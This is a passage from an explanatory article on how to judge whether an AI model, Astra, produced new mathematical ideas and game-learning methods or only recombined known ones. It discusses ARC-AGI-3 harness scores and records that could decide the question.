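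If the model had access to the main ideas, the result may be only composition, even though no published paper contained the answer. To settle this, investigators would need OpenAI's training data, the prompts and a record of what the model could access while it worked. A literature search and a formal check of the proof can't settle it.

### Games with unknown rules

The ARC-AGI-3 test, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, poses a different kind of unsolved problem. Its games come without instructions, so a player has to learn the rules by playing. People can solve all of the games, but the best model scored 0.50% when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

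In September, the foundation tested Astra with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own system for managing the model's context. The standard score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models. The higher score shows that Astra can work out the rules of nearly every game when it has a suitable way to track what it has tried. Since the model was the same in both tests, the difference must come from the harness, not from better procedures stored in the model's parameters.

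These scores are good evidence that Astra can learn rules during a test, because knowing how to explore doesn't tell a player what each button does in a new game. They are weaker evidence that it devised its own method of exploring. OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games, which could teach it a general routine of trying an action, noting what changes and planning from there. Training could also teach it common types of rule, so that it would only have to recognise and combine them. We would need to know which games were in the training data to tell what Astra learned beforehand.

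### What records could decide between the two readings

Conlon and colleagues come closest to saying that these results are composition at great scale and speed. They write that Astra's proof, like many recent AI breakthroughs, relies heavily on methods that researchers developed over several years. Riordan and Scott's description of the tree proof fits construction better, although they don't use the term. Adamczewski and Bloom thought that solutions to their chosen problems would very probably contain important new ideas, but they say that experts need time to tell such ideas from repackaged ones.

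Composition better explains the solution to problem 571, where specialists have identified the parts. For problem 548, the most useful evidence would come from searching Astra's training data for the same counting argument in any field. Epoch AI has published transcripts of some attempts, including the model's reasoning and the code it ran. If Astra used the offline library, a transcript could show which papers it opened, but it might not show where an idea came from, because a model's written steps don't always match the computation behind its answer.

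Researchers could also remove the most relevant papers from the library and repeat the attempt. If the model still succeeded, it might have learned the same methods in pretraining, so a full test would require training another model without those papers.

Even with complete records, experts would have to judge whether a combination of methods was routine, and a proof often looks more obvious once someone has explained it. They could reduce this bias by writing down which known methods they would try, and how they might combine them, before a model attempts the problem. A solution that used none of those methods would be better evidence of construction than praise from experts who had already seen the solution.
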